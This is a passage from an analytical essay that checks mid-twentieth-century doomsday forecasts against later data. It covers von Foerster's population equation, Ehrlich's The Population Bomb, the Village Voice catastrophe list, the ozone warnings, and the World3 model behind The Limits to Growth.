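where K is a constant and t₀ − t is the time left before a fixed date, t₀. The population doubles whenever the time left halves. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, and N becomes infinite at t₀.

They found the date by fitting a slightly more general curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In this curve, the time left is raised to a power. The best fit had an exponent of 0.99, a K of 179 billion, and a t₀ of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The curve typically came within about 7% of the estimates. The central date falls in mid-November 2026, and von Foerster chose Friday the 13th, which was also his birthday. "It was a joke," the population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

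Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death." They observed that people had fed themselves through several technological revolutions, and expected them to go on doing so for at least three more generations.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
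| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

The equation did well for three decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was larger than the equation predicted. Demographers had scorned the equation from the start, because in its last year and a half it requires the population to double in less time than a pregnancy takes, which is impossible. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), a repost of a report from *Science*, quotes one of them, Harold Dorn, as predicting that the equation would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The equation did prove unreliable, but later than Dorn predicted.

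The growth rate departed from the forecast before the total population did. By 1980 the equation required growth of 2.1% a year, but the actual rate had fallen to about 1.8% from a peak of a little over 2% in the 1960s. The fast growth of that decade had put the population ahead of the curve, so the failure did not show in the totals for another decade. By 2000 the equation required 3.7%, and the actual rate was about 1.3%.

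Cohen argues that the forecast failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and now have a little over two. The world's population is about 8.3 billion. DeGeurin notes in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births.

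Von Foerster may not have meant the date as a forecast. The paper's subtitle made it conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster wanted people to act. The paper does end by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring the average family down to just over two children. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned laws and heavy taxes on larger families. Family size has since fallen almost to that level, in most countries without such laws or taxes.

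### Three horsemen

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. He wrote it with his wife Anne, though only his name was on the cover, and it sold more than two million copies. The book opens by declaring that the battle to feed humanity is over. It predicts that hundreds of millions of people will starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing can prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

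He began with the fact that a population stops growing only when births fall or deaths rise, and called these the "birth rate solution" and the "death rate solution". He argued that emigration to other planets would not help, citing a calculation that Americans would have to cut their standard of living to 18% of its level for a year to pay for sending one day's increase in the world's population to the stars.

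Ehrlich was right up to this point, but his claim that births would not fall in time was doubtful. He thought family planning had failed because people in poor countries wanted large families, and contraception only helped them have the number they wanted. In one programme in rural Punjab, more than half of the women who came for help already had six or more children. But earlier in the book he had explained that births fell in countries that industrialised because children became expensive and less useful on the farm, so people wanted fewer of them. He did not expect this to happen soon enough in the poor countries.

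That left the death rate solution, which he wrote in the second chapter might come through war, pestilence or famine, "three of the four apocalyptic horsemen". He expected famine to play some part in any case. Crowding and malnutrition would help old diseases return, and a new influenza might kill 500 million people, perhaps after escaping from a biological weapons laboratory. Nuclear weapons had made war far deadlier than before.

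Ehrlich then tells three stories about the next fifteen years or so. In the first, a starving China sends troops into a war in Thailand, the United States uses nuclear weapons against China, and fallout from five Chinese bombs detonated off the west coast kills more than 100 million Americans. In the second, famine spreads across three continents, a plague kills 65% of Egyptians, smog kills 90,000 people in Los Angeles, and a general nuclear war then leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. The third is meant to be optimistic, and Ehrlich challenges readers to write a more optimistic one. In it, the United States rations food and stops sending it to countries it considers beyond hope, the Pope approves contraception, and perhaps half a billion people starve before an international programme begins to rebuild. Ehrlich calls this one-fifth of the world's population, although nine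 pages earlier he correctly gave the same number as one in seven.

Ehrlich described the stories as "possibilities, not predictions" and said that none would come true as told. This was sensible, because each story depended on a long and unlikely chain of events. In the same sentence, however, he said that they showed "the kinds of disasters that will occur", which predicted that something like them would happen. Doubting a particular event, such as the war in Thailand, therefore did not refute the forecast. Ehrlich also challenged readers to find a better outcome, though he had given no evidence that half a billion deaths was close to the best anyone could hope for.

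Other writers soon dropped the distinction. In November 1969 the *Michigan Daily*, a student newspaper, printed a timetable of disasters by decade. Kohn and Weir (1969), who quoted Ehrlich throughout, listed smog killing 90,000 people in Los Angeles in one week in the 1970s, the same number as in Ehrlich's second story. They warned that if people came to accept mass death as a cure for overpopulation, their timetable would become "not only possible but probable".

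All three stories also depend on the premise that food production would fall behind population. Famine drives China into the war, brings down governments in Latin America and makes the Egyptians easy victims of plague. War and disease could have come without famine, but Ehrlich expected them soon because he expected hunger, so if the food supply held up, he would lose most of his case for them too.

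### Wheat, births and famine after 1968

Ehrlich relied on good authorities. He quoted Raymond Ewell, who could not see how India would feed another 200 million people by 1980, and Louis Bean, who thought India's 1967–68 grain harvest of about 95 million tonnes was close to a ceiling. Bean gave odds of two to one that production would stay between 88 and 96 million tonnes for the next two or three years, one of the few numerical probabilities in the literature. An Indian official hoped the country would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, but Ehrlich wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who agreed.

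India harvested about 108 million tonnes of grain in 1970–71. Most of the increase was in wheat, whose harvest had roughly doubled in four years. Norman Borlaug's team in Mexico had bred wheat with short, stiff stems. Traditional varieties grow tall and fall over when heavily fertilised, but the short ones stay upright and put more of their growth into grain. Breeders in the Philippines did the same for rice. With irrigation and fertiliser, the new seeds raised yields greatly, and the change became known as the Green Revolution. Cereal yields worldwide averaged about 1.6 tonnes per hectare in 1968 and are over 4 tonnes today.

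Ehrlich knew about the new varieties and called them a hopeful sign that nobody could yet evaluate. Others had practical doubts. Kohn and Weir describe American advisers in Turkey who persuaded farmers to clear the stones from their fields so that tractors could work. Those who did so lost their crops, because the stones had been keeping moisture in the soil. But Kohn and Weir also quote G. Gregory Robinson, a veteran of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, who said the technology existed "to eliminate the spectre of hunger for a long time", provided that people used it everywhere.

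Famine killed a few million people in the 1970s, notably in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia, rather than hundreds of millions. The world's death rate, which Ehrlich had said must rise, fell from about 13 per thousand in the late 1960s to about 8 now. Particle News' *Paul R. Ehrlich Dies at 93, Leaving a Polarizing Population Legacy* (2026) credits the Green Revolution, wider trade and faster international help in emergencies. Falling births mattered too, but they could do little to reduce the demand for food in the 1970s because most of the people who would need it were already alive.

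The worst famine of the century had ended six years before Ehrlich's book came out. Tens of millions of people died in China between 1959 and 1961, mainly because of government policy, and outsiders did not learn its scale until the 1980s. Most large famines since then have also had political causes. War and government violence led to famine in Cambodia in the 1970s and Sudan in the 2020s, whereas Ehrlich had expected hunger to lead to war.

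If every death in which poor nutrition played a part is counted, hunger killed millions of people a year, most of them small children, and it still kills many. Ehrlich put the number who would starve in 1968 at three and a half million or more and called it "a mere handful" beside what was coming. If ordinary malnutrition counts as the catastrophe he predicted, it was already happening when he wrote and has been shrinking since.

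Ehrlich also cannot claim that his warning averted the famine. India imported Mexican wheat seed on a large scale in 1966, two years before *The Population Bomb* was published, and Borlaug had started work in the 1940s. Earlier alarm about population helped persuade American foundations to pay for crop research, so those who raised it deserve some credit. Ehrlich's own wording also undermines the claim, because he had said that the famines would come whatever anyone did.

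### A bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. According to Perry (2026), in *Should we fear falling birth rates more than overpopulation?*, Ehrlich predicted that the prices of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten would rise over the next ten years, and Simon predicted that they would fall. Ehrlich and two colleagues had picked the metals, and the stake was the change in the inflation-adjusted price of $200 worth of each. The world added more than 800 million people during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

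The bet is famous partly because its terms were clear. Both sides agreed in advance on the endpoint, the date and the measure, which hardly any other forecaster of catastrophe has done. But the bet is weak evidence about population. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the booms of the 1970s, then a recession cut demand, and in 1985 the international cartel that had propped up tin prices collapsed. Economists have since rerun the bet from other starting years and found that Ehrlich would have won in many cases. He would have won easily in the decade from 2001, when China was buying metal for its new cities.

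The five metals were also a weaker test than they appear, because a world recession lowers all their prices together. Ehrlich's main forecast had been about food, and better evidence against him is that grain also became cheaper in real terms between the mid-1970s and 2000, while the number of people eating it rose by half.

Ehrlich never accepted that he had been basically wrong. In 2009 he and Anne Ehrlich published a defence of the book in which they conceded that its scenarios had been a tactical mistake, because critics kept reading them as predictions. They also admitted underestimating the Green Revolution. But they thought the book had been too optimistic about the longer term, since it said little about climate change and wider damage to the natural systems that farming depends on. This argument is serious and may yet prove right, but it concerns a different, later disaster than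 the one the book described.

He had also argued, in a last chapter called "What If I'm Wrong?", that the policies would do good even if the famines never came. This overlooks the harm that coercion can do. Danny Dorling, in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), says that Ehrlich's emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies. Ehrlich died in March 2026. In December, Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked a leading scientific journal's tribute that called him a visionary. She objected that the tribute left out his support for compulsory sterilisation in India, for which he had wanted the United States to supply helicopters and surgical instruments.

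### A crisis of crises

In 1969 the biophysicist John Platt published an article in *Science* that ranked the world's dangers by how many people each would affect, how badly, and how soon it would reach a crisis. Nuclear war came first, with famine and ecological damage below it. Grading dangers this way is more useful than simply listing them because it separates a danger's size from its timing, but it doesn't give the probability that the danger will occur.

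Platt's most interesting claim, in a passage that the website Laetus in Praesens reprints, was that the dangers were arriving together as "a crisis of crises", and that few governments were ready for several at once. This is a better argument than adding up separate routes to disaster, because one crisis can make another more dangerous. If a government struggling with famine handles a border dispute badly as a result, someone who judged each danger on its own would have rated both too low. It also follows that solving one problem makes the others easier to manage, and something like this happened when the harvests improved.

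Platt thought there was still time to act. In *What We Must Do*, he called for research centres on the scale of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, to work on peacekeeping, food, contraception and much else. He pointed out that society can change quickly, since more than half of the major social innovations since 1940 had caught on in less than twelve years, and the contraceptive pill in under ten. But he concluded that "the time is horribly short." He borrowed a figure for nuclear war from the physicist Leo Szilard, who had put the "half-life" of the human race at ten to twenty years. That means an even chance of disaster within that time, or about 3% to 7% a year. At those rates, the chance of getting from 1969 to 2026 without such a disaster would have been between 2% and 14%.

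Governments did not build his centres on anything like that scale. The closest equivalent was an international network of crop research institutes, which donors set up in 1971 around the laboratories that had bred the new wheat and rice. Nobody made a similar effort for most of his other crises, and civilisation survived. This suggests he overestimated either the danger or the amount of organised science needed to avert it.

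### Ten catastrophes, with probabilities

In early 1975 the New York newspaper The Village Voice printed *The 10 Most Likely Real-Life Catastrophes*, which comes closer than any of these to a proper forecast. It lists ten calamities, though it announces a dozen, and gives each a probability, a size and a timetable.

| Catastrophe | Probability | Possible size | Timetable | Result by December 2026 |
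|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather warfare | Uncertain | End of mankind | "?" | None on any such scale; a treaty of 1977 forbids it |
| Climate cooling | Good | Hundreds of millions dead | Immediate future | The world warmed by about 1°C |
| Climate heating | Fair to good | Hundreds of millions dead, up to all mankind | 25 to 250 years | Warming came, far short of this toll; still open |
| Loss of the ozone layer | Highly uncertain | End of all life | Starting now | The layer thinned and is recovering |
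| Peacetime nuclear calamity | Uncertain | End of higher forms of life | 40 years at least | Chernobyl and Fukushima, far smaller; still open |
| New killer virus | Remote | Hundreds of millions dead | Any time | HIV has killed more than 40 million |
| Earthquake | 100% | 560,000 or more dead | Any time | Tangshan, 1976: official toll about 242,000 |
| Hurricane | 100% | 1 million dead | Any time | Bangladesh, 1991: about 140,000 dead |
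| Famine | Almost a certainty | 50 million dead a year | "This year?" | Never close to this |
| Worldwide anarchy | Good | Universal | 20 to 100 years | Has not happened; still open |

None of the ten disasters has reached the size forecast, with the possible exception of the earthquake, since some early estimates of the deaths at Tangshan in China exceeded 650,000. All the famines of the last fifty years have killed fewer people than the newspaper expected famine to kill in a single year. The newspaper rated a new virus as the least likely disaster on the list, but HIV, which doctors first recognised in 1981, has killed more people than anything else on it, and Covid-19 has since killed many millions more.

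Only five of the ten entries can be scored. Three are rated "uncertain", which isn't a probability, and the forecast periods for heating and anarchy won't end for decades. For the other five, we assume that "almost a certainty" means 95%, "good" 70% and "remote" 5%. The next table gives the halved Brier score for each. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. One column counts only disasters of the stated size, using the official figure for Tangshan, and the other counts any serious event of the kind.

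| Catastrophe | Probability assumed | Score at the stated size | Score for any serious event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Hurricane | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Famine | 95% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Cooling | 70% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| New virus | 5% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Average | | 0.68 | 0.28 |

The first average is very poor, and the second is about as good as tossing a coin. Five forecasts are too few to rank any forecaster, and reading the wording differently would change the figures slightly. The gap between the columns matters more, and the newspaper's text explains it. In each case the newspaper printed the probability of an ordinary disaster beside the size of the worst one. A major earthquake somewhere was certain, but the figure of 560,000 was an estimate for a direct hit on Tokyo, probably with a tsunami. The figure of a million hurricane deaths was for a forty-foot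 surge in Bangladesh. For famine, the article forecast five to seven million child deaths a year in South Asia in the coming decade, and up to 50 million only in a drought year if the world had no emergency food stocks.

Several of the ten entries were also linked, again largely through food. Cooling was supposed to kill by ruining harvests, and anarchy would follow from famine or a fight over energy. The article also warned of nuclear blackmail by starving countries and epidemics among the hungry. Earthquakes and hurricanes did not depend on food, and they were the two dangers the newspaper could be sure would occur in some form.

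It also got some dangers right for the wrong reasons. The heating entry was mainly about waste heat from power stations and engines, which, according to the article, might equal the heat of the sun in 250 years. Carbon dioxide came last, as an additional worry. Greenhouse gases have caused nearly all the warming, and the direct effect of waste heat is roughly a hundredth as large. The nuclear entry concerned a future with 24,000 breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they use. The world has about 440 reactors, of which only a handful are breeders.

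### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The Village Voice reported that the CFCs already released would remove 3% to 6% of the ozone layer, and that a 5% loss would cause 8,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

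The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by a large fraction every spring, much faster than anyone had predicted. Chlorine from CFCs was the cause, but it was reacting on the surface of icy clouds that the earlier calculations had ignored. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve production of the main CFCs. They tightened it repeatedly, every country joined, and production of the gases it controls has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by the 2060s.

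The claim that this warning averted a disaster is well supported. The treaty was solely about CFCs, CFC production had been rising again in the years before it, and in a later simulation of a world without controls, about two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. That loss would have been disastrous for health and farming, though it probably would not have ended all life.

The 1977 treaty against weather warfare banned weapons that barely existed. American aircraft had seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh trail from 1967 to 1972, during the Vietnam War, to wash out the roads, and rainfall rose by 30% or more in some areas. But nobody could aim a hurricane or set off an earthquake, then or now, so the absence of a weather war is very weak evidence about whether the warning was right.

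### The four questions

Famine, plague and war on the scale that Ehrlich described did not occur in the 1970s or afterwards. His three forecasts failed largely together, because the food did not run out. HIV is a partial exception, but it fits his theory poorly because it did not need a famine to spread around the world, and did so while people were on the whole eating better.

Ehrlich gave no probabilities and stated as a certainty that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve." He did so in the first pages of the book, on the basis of famine alone, before he had mentioned plague or war. His scenarios made the danger easier to picture, and perhaps harder to argue with, but he was already certain without them. Von Foerster named only one route to disaster, which was not famine, and his equation failed because births fell, which also undermines Ehrlich's longer-term forecast. So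 listing several routes to disaster does not seem to have been the main source of the error here. The list did more harm in the Village Voice, where the row of short entries encouraged the newspaper to print a probability beside a size that did not belong to it.

Most of what the forecasters missed was good news. Ehrlich did not foresee how much cheap grain there would be, and neither he nor von Foerster foresaw that parents in poor countries would choose smaller families within a generation. The forecasters also missed some bad news, including the clouds over Antarctica, which made the ozone problem worse than the experts had thought. None of them included an "any other way" entry, which would have covered such surprises.

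## Collapse whichever limit is lifted: The Limits to Growth, 1972 to today

The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* went on sale in March 1972, four years after *The Population Bomb*. The Club was an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials. Its co-founder, the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei, thought the world's problems were too entangled to solve one at a time. In June 1970 the group invited Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to a meeting in Switzerland. Forrester had invented system dynamics, a method of simulating factories and cities on a computer. On the flight home he sketched a model of the whole world. Hecox (1976) reports in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that the Volkswagen Foundation then paid $250,000 for a team of seventeen at MIT, led by Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows, to develop the model. Meadows, Randers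 and Meadows (1972), with William Behrens, wrote up the results for general readers, and the book sold about ten million copies.

Ehrlich's forecast depended on food running out, so a few good harvests were enough to refute it. *The Limits to Growth* was harder to refute because, whenever one limit was removed from its simulated world, growth continued only until another limit ended it.

### How World3 works

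The team called their model World3. It has five sectors, for population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. Each sector has stocks, such as people, farmland or factories, and flows that raise or lower them, such as births and deaths. Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, who translated the program line by line to see how its parts fit together, compares the stocks to vats and the flows to pipes with valves. The program moves forward in small steps of time and updates every stock by the same rule:

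new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Of the roughly 150 equations, 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. Hayes found that most of the difficulty lies in the others, which connect one part of the model to another. Life expectancy, for example, depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding, and the team had to decide whether to add these four effects or multiply them, which can give very different results. They multiplied them and kept the result between 20 and 80 years. They also had to supply more than 400 numbers. Hardly any worldwide data existed on pollution's effect on life expectancy, so they guessed that ten times the 1970 level would barely shorten lives and a hundred times would shorten them greatly.

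In *The Limits to Growth*, two loops drive growth. People have children, who grow up and have more children, and factories make the machinery for more factories. As industry grows it uses up resources, and the remaining ones take more capital to extract. *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (Turner, 2008) reports that extraction takes 5% of the world's industrial capital while more than about half the original stock is left, and 60% when a quarter is left. That leaves too little capital to replace worn-out machinery, so industry shrinks, farms lose their fertiliser and hospitals lose their supplies.

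Without delays, growth might slow gently as it neared a limit. But children take about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and a population can keep growing for up to seventy years after families have shrunk to two children. Some pollutants take twenty years to cause illness. The book compares growth with such delays to driving blindfolded while a passenger gives directions, which is safe only at very low speed. By the time anyone responds, population and industry have passed the level that the land and resources can support, and then they fall. The team called this overshoot and collapse.

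### One limit after another

Each run of the model starts in 1900, roughly follows history until 1970 and continues to 2100. The standard run assumes no great change in people's values or in how the economy works. In later runs, the team added one improvement after another, most of them taking effect in the model from 1975.

| Change to the model | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None (the standard run) | Resources run down |
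| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also recycling, so that industry needs a quarter as much new material per unit of output | Pollution |
| Also three-quarters less pollution per unit of output | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
| Also twice the yield per hectare | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control instead of the higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Food, resources and pollution at once |

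Some of the improvements made the ending worse. With recycling, population reached about the same peak as before, then fell faster and further.

Extra resources help so little because use grows exponentially. The team assumed enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 4% a year, that supply lasts only about 61 years. Twice as much lasts 78 years, and ten times as much lasts 118. Growth also offsets cuts in pollution. After the team doubled farm yields in the model, industrial output quadrupled, which cancelled the three-quarters cut in pollution per unit of output.

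From these runs the team concluded that the world system tends to grow exponentially and then collapse. They wrote that this conclusion appeared to be "justified under all the assumptions we have tested so far." Without major change, they wrote, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest." They said the model was valid only until a collapse began, because people would behave differently after that.

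The Limits to Growth says that all these runs assume people let population and industry grow until something stops them. The team then dropped that assumption. Holding population steady from 1975 did not prevent a collapse, because industry went on growing and used up the resources. Holding industry steady while population grew did not prevent one either. Holding both steady avoided the severe collapse, but industry still used up resources quickly, and shortages eventually reduced its output. To keep the world stable, the team also had to add recycling, pollution control, soil care, longer-lasting machinery and a shift from goods to services. Average income in that world was about half the American level of the time.

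Adopting a slightly looser version of these policies in 2000 was too late. In the extra 25 years of growth, the simulated world used as many resources as it would otherwise have used in 125. In the model, any one of several limits was enough to cause collapse, and avoiding it required many policies at once.

### Dead rabbits

The economist William Nordhaus thought the team had found the same result several times over. In 1973 he attacked an earlier version of the model, which Forrester had published separately. He returned to the subject when the MIT authors brought out an updated book, *Beyond the Limits*, in 1992. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, lists four conditions, any of which will eventually end growth:

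1. industry cannot do without a resource that is running out;
2. farmers cannot grow food without land, which is fixed;
3. population rises whenever incomes do;
4. pollution rises in step with output towards a catastrophic threshold.

World3 met all four, but each leads to collapse only if technology does not keep improving. Doubling the resources or the harvest once does not change that assumption. Nordhaus compared the team to a conjuror who puts "nothing but dead bunnies" into a hat and then pulls out dead rabbits.

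He made the point with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Output depends on labour, natural resources, land, capital and the level of technology. With the weights he chose to match the economy of the time,

growth of output per head = (h − 0.2n − 0.1r) / 0.8

where h is the yearly improvement in technology, n is the growth of population and r is the rate at which the supply of resources shrinks. The term 0.2n is the drag from sharing land and resources among more people, and 0.1r is the drag from resources running down. Nordhaus set n at 1% a year and r at 0.5%, so the two drags add up to 0.25%.

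If technology stands still, output per head falls by about 0.3% a year and is 27% lower after a century. If technology improves by 1% a year, output per head grows by 0.9% a year and is two and a half times as high after a century. Rich countries had managed 1% to 2%. This one change to the model therefore lifts the limits on both land and resources, as one would expect if the two routes to collapse shared a premise. The result is also very sensitive to the rate of improvement, since the simulated society declines for ever if the rate is just below 0.25% a year, while living standards rise for ever if it is just above.

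Nordhaus's calculation also depends on the assumption that people can always replace scarce land and materials with more labour and machinery. It leaves out pollution, which needs technology designed specifically to reduce it. In his example, if doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air were catastrophic, and emissions per unit of output could not fall, the world economy could grow only about a quarter larger than it was in 1992. It has since grown to about two and a half times its 1992 size. Each unit of output now causes roughly a third less carbon dioxide, but output has grown so much that emissions from fossil fuels have still risen by about two-thirds. The MIT team's argument is therefore stronger for pollution than for food or metals. Climate science supports the pollution argument independently, since, as Hayes points out, climate models are based on well-understood physics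 and decades of careful measurement, and World3 is not.

Thirteen researchers at the University of Sussex had reached a similar view of World3 in *Models of Doom* (1973), finding that steady technical progress in every sector postponed the catastrophes indefinitely. Resources' *limits to the growth debate*, written about four years after the book came out, praised their work and faulted the MIT team for ignoring prices. When copper becomes expensive, people recycle it or use aluminium. In World3, scarcity raises the cost of extraction but does not trigger recycling or pollution control, which the person running the program has to switch on. MacNeil (2025) gives a critical account of the dispute in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*.

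The MIT team replied that their original model did include technology, in the form of better medicine, birth control, higher farm yields and the discovery of new resources. They had left recycling and pollution control for the user to switch on because they did not believe these arrive by themselves. They said the Sussex group treated technical change as a "cost free, purely beneficial, miraculous force", and that anyone who puts exponential technology into a model will get exponential growth out of it. Forrester and two colleagues replied to Nordhaus that he had looked at the equations one at a time and missed the feedback between them. A later defence on the website Resilience adds that economists expect gradual change, whereas complex systems sometimes crash.

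The remark about exponential technology is fair, but it applies equally to the runs in the book, where each improvement came once and then stopped. If industry grows by 4% a year, growth cancels out a single three-quarters cut in pollution per unit in about 35 years, while cutting it by about 4% every year holds total pollution level for as long as the cuts continue. The team never showed readers a run with continuing improvement, though that would have looked more like the previous two centuries of industrial history. Nobody could be sure that history would go on in the same way, and growth in US output per hour worked had slowed from 2.9% a year before 1973 to 0.9% in the years to 1989. But because all seven runs assume that improvements stop, they are much closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

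Nordhaus wrote that critics would have gone too far if they had said a decline could not happen, because prices can signal scarcity but not prevent it. He thought the outcome depended on how fast technology improves and how easily people can replace what runs out, which could be learned only from data.

### Dates that have passed

Donella Meadows, the book's lead author, wrote about sixteen years after publication that "we didn't make predictions". She and her colleagues had left the vertical scales off their graphs to discourage readers from looking up figures. But a simulation that runs to 2100 has to place events in particular years, and Nordhaus read some of those dates from the 1992 version. In its baseline run, food per head peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades. Industrial output per head peaks around 2010 and then falls by about 4% a year. Population peaks around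 2035 and falls by more than half by 2100.

The next table gives rounded world averages from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the steel industry's world association.

| Per person | 1990 | 2010 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food supply, kilocalories a day | 2,600 | 2,850 | nearly 3,000 (2022) |
| Cereal harvest, kg a year | 335 | 320 | 365 (2025) |
| Steel production, kg a year | 145 | 205 | 225 (2025) |

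Food per head has risen by about an eighth since 1994. A 40% fall would have left the average person with about 1,600 kilocalories a day, too little for most adults to live on for long. The cereal harvest gave the pessimists some support for a time, since it dropped to about 315 kg a head in 1994 and took many years to recover. But this was partly because farming shrank in the former Soviet Union and Western governments paid farmers to leave land idle, and the 2025 harvest was a record.

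Industrial output did not start to fall in 2010 either. Manufacturing output per head, adjusted for inflation, is roughly a quarter higher than it was then. If it had fallen at the rate in the baseline run, it would have been more than 40% lower by 2024. Steel production per head has fallen from a peak of nearly 250 kg in 2021, mainly because China is building fewer homes. Output per head may therefore have stopped growing in some kinds of heavy industry. If so, the cause so far is weak demand, whereas in World3 it is a shortage of materials.

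The population figures were more accurate. MacNeil notes that the 1972 book projected 7 billion people by 2002, about eight years too early. One of the Sussex critics had expected that projection to be too low.

Food per head has risen for three decades in which World3 showed it falling. A defender can say that the dates come from one version of a model that nobody built for exact timing. That would excuse a peak that came ten years late, but it is a weaker excuse for the error about food, because a lack of food is one of the main things that drive up the death rate in the model.

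### Three comparisons with the data

Other researchers have compared the model with real data and judged it favourably. Turner took figures for 1970 to 2000 on the eight quantities in the 1972 graphs, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. He compared them with the standard run, a run with every technical improvement, and a run in which people also limit population and industry. The data best fitted the standard run, in which collapse comes around the middle of this century. He repeated the comparison in 2012 and 2014 with the same result.

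Gaya Herrington, a sustainability researcher, tested more quantities, ten in all, with later data and a 2004 version of World3. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) is her master's thesis, written under an earlier surname, and she published a journal version in 2021. *The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) lists the four runs she chose, including one with twice the resources, which Turner had left out. For each quantity, she checked how far each run was from the latest figure, whether it was changing at a similar rate, and its average error since 1990. She then counted how often each run came closest.

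| Run | How it ends | Times closest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse as resources run down | 4 |
| Business as usual, twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Moderate decline as technology grows costly | 7 |
| Stabilised world | No collapse | 3 |

When runs tied, Branderhorst counted them all, and for two of the ten quantities no run was close enough to count. She had expected business as usual to fit best again, but the two runs below it in the table fitted better, and she could not tell which of those two was closer. One ends in a steep collapse and the other in a decline that she thought might be a relatively soft landing. She explained that the runs hardly differ before 2020, so a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

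The fit was also poorest on important measures. Actual food per head was higher than in any of the four runs, and the death rate had begun to rise in all four runs but not in the real world.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model itself. Their program varied 35 of the model's parameters, one at a time, and kept the changes that brought the output closer to eight series of world data covering up to fifty years. This reduced the average error by 18% compared with the business-as-usual scenario. The adjusted model still overshot and collapsed because resources ran down, and the decline started between 2024 and 2030.

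With 35 numbers to adjust, some improvement in fit was almost certain, and some of the new values are strange. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, and the delay before pollution causes harm rose from 20 years to 116. The fit for food and resources became slightly worse, although resource depletion causes the collapse in the adjusted model. Nebel and colleagues say their work is valid only for the rising part of the curves, because a collapsing society would reorganise itself in ways the equations do not cover.

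They pointed to some early signs of trouble. An index of human welfare had fallen after 2019 and the world's death rate had risen in 2020, but Covid-19 explains both, and both had largely recovered by 2023. Growth in industrial production was slowing, though they saw no turning point yet. At the end of 2026, almost three years into their seven-year window, there is no sign of a general fall in food or manufacturing output per head.

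### Why a good fit tells so little

A forecast of collapse and a forecast of continued growth can match for the first fifty years. If both put the world's population in 2000 at about six billion, an actual population of six billion that year is not evidence for one over the other. Von Foerster's equation for world population also fitted well for three decades, even though it predicted that the population would become infinite.

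The choice of runs makes the problem worse, because Turner and Herrington compared the data only with runs of World3, and in nearly all of these growth ends in some kind of decline. The alternatives to business as usual assume that the whole world adopted strict pollution control, or two-child families, from a given year. That did not happen, so business as usual fits better. The better fit is good evidence that governments ignored the book's advice, but testing whether ignoring it leads to collapse would also require a rival model in which technology keeps improving and growth continues, and a comparison of how well the two models fit the data after their predictions diverged.

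Defenders are right, though, that the original forecast is not yet due. Turner complains that critics have for decades wrongly claimed the book predicted collapse by 2000. The latest date it gives for the end of growth is in the 2070s, and the standard run turns down in the first half of this century. Someone who gave collapse by 2100 a 50% chance in 1972 would have had little reason to change their mind by 2000. The years since then are more informative because the curves begin to separate. The best-measured curves, food and deaths, have followed the more favorable path.

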